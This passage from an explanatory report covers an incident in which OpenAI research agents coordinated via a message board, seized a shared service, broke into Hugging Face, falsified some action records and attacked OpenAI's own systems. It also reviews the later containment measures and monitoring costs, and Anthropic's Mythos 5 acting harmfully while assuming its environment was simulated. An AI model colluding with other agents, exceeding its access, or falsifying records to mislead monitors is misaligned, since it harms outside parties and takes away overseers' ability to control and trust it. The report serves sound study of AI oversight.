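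OpenAI's failure to recognise the danger mattered more than the speed of its agents. On June 27 an alert led staff to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run that were already exchanging messages and probing the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service, but OpenAI resumed its tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Slower agents would have given OpenAI more time, but it already had more than a week after the first alert.

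**Tirelessness.** OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. The first successful extraction of files from Hugging Face came more than two days after the first message on the main board. A one-day limit on every run would have stopped the board's founder before the extraction, but a successor already had its notes. As in the translation job, removing one advantage may not be enough when another can replace it. OpenAI would have had to both limit running time and clear or isolate the shared memory.

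An interruption during the incident came close to being an experiment on this point. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack, for a reason the investigators couldn't establish. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. But the agents had found nothing useful about the scoring by then, so the interruption may not explain the whole decline. Some of the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut them off.

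**Copyability.** As one would expect from many copies with the same disposition, the rate of participation was high and there were no warnings. But most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board, so copies in different situations behaved differently. Using more than one model might not have helped much, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool and thinks this taught them to collaborate through other channels too, so the two models may have shared a habit without being copies of each other.

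### What the investigators could and couldn't see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. On the first visit they worked mainly with about 285 transcripts. They later received 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, and substantially revised their account. They estimate that their final data cover a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board, so their broad account of how the agents worked together is fairly reliable.

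The causes are less clear. OpenAI set the investigation period at June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from July 7 or later. The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems fell outside that period. OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether its safeguards were adequate, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Fortune (2026) reported what OpenAI had left out and noted the narrow time window.

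OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. They acknowledge that, when drafting the report and deciding on redactions, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

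Most of the transcripts were very long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the reading. The same advantages that made the attack hard to follow made it possible to investigate it in six days. The model's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators took some time to find. The investigators saw no sign that the model had misled them, but they couldn't rule it out because there was far too much material for three people to check.

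The accounts disagree about how reliable the records are. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they received from OpenAI. The false entries were small tests and easy to spot, so they probably don't change the account of what happened in the attack. They matter for oversight because a monitor's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the records it reads.

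OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may be rare, but the incident looks more like the worst case of a recurring problem, because agents had been leaving messages since May, had taken over the shared service in June and attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure in July. Schneier asks why OpenAI faces no charges under American computer-crime law, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its creator's control. The outside investigation couldn't settle the question of responsibility because it did not examine OpenAI's decisions.

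### OpenAI's new limits and their cost

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25 and removed the shared software service from the test environment. Less than two months later, another research model gained limited access to the internet, so the repairs made after July were evidently not enough. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The second incident was a separate escape from a restricted environment, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

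OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A central control can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The last column of the table is mostly inference, except for the cost of monitoring and the length of the pause.

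| Measure | Advantage it limits | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Training without live internet access | Tool access | Agents can't practise on live websites or look up recent information |
| Halt within 35 seconds | Speed and parallelism, once someone gives the order | A false alarm interrupts useful runs |
| Automated monitoring of reasoning and actions | None directly, but it helps reviewers keep up with fast, numerous agents | About 20% in computing |
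| Reviews before staff use and before release | Copyability, by delaying wider use of a model | People wait longer for better models |
| The September pause | All six, for the models it covered | Eleven days of training and evaluation |

The halt is useful only after somebody has noticed a problem. In its August plan, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and gave them another 30 to check whether it was a false alarm before they had to pause the work. If 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 252,000 actions in that hour and another 2,450 in the 35 seconds after the order. Shortening that hour by a minute would therefore prevent more actions than making the halt instantaneous. In July, OpenAI took eleven days from the first message to detect the problem, so the speed of the halt would have made almost no difference.

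OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company already knew what to look for when it made this claim, so the monitoring may do less well against something new. Monitors also depend partly on what models write in their reasoning, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says doesn't always reflect their motives accurately. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring takes enough extra computing to matter commercially. If it adds a fifth to the computing a job needs, a company with a fixed amount of hardware can do about 17% less work.

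Stopping agents from exchanging messages would limit what large groups can do, but it would also keep productive teams from sharing discoveries. OpenAI considers communication between agents useful when it goes through an approved channel. A company could let agents on the same team communicate while keeping separate jobs apart. It would lose little by separating unrelated jobs, such as those in ExploitGym, where OpenAI had never intended the agents to cooperate.

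OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, also argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI hopes the documents will eventually resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which set out evidence that a system is safe, but it acknowledges that AI is harder to analyse. This requirement would slow development at the stage where OpenAI found its agents had learned some of the behaviour behind the attack.

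Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Its engineers switched to an open-weight model on their own hardware. Agents running on that model went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days it would normally take. Hugging Face does not oppose the filters, but recommends that companies have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Agents' speed and parallelism can therefore help people regain control if they have access to agents when they need them.

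### Anthropic's case for continuing

Anthropic has had similar incidents. It said that its Mythos 5 model showed "motivated reasoning" when it kept treating its environment as simulated despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The model was also willing to take harmful actions to complete a task, according to Fortune. Both companies partly blamed their reinforcement-learning environments.

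The companies responded differently. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, and OpenAI also believed its test environment was secure before July. Anthropic's test of its automated code reviewer doesn't show whether the safeguards would hold, because it measured how well the reviewer finds mistakes in code, not whether it would catch an agent trying to evade it.

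If Anthropic cut live internet access during training, a model that assumed its environment was simulated would usually be right, and when it was wrong, it could do little harm outside that environment. Agents that do employees' everyday work can't be protected this way, because they need access to the company's real code and data. Anthropic could limit their permissions and require approval for the most dangerous actions, though this would mean more waiting and more human review.
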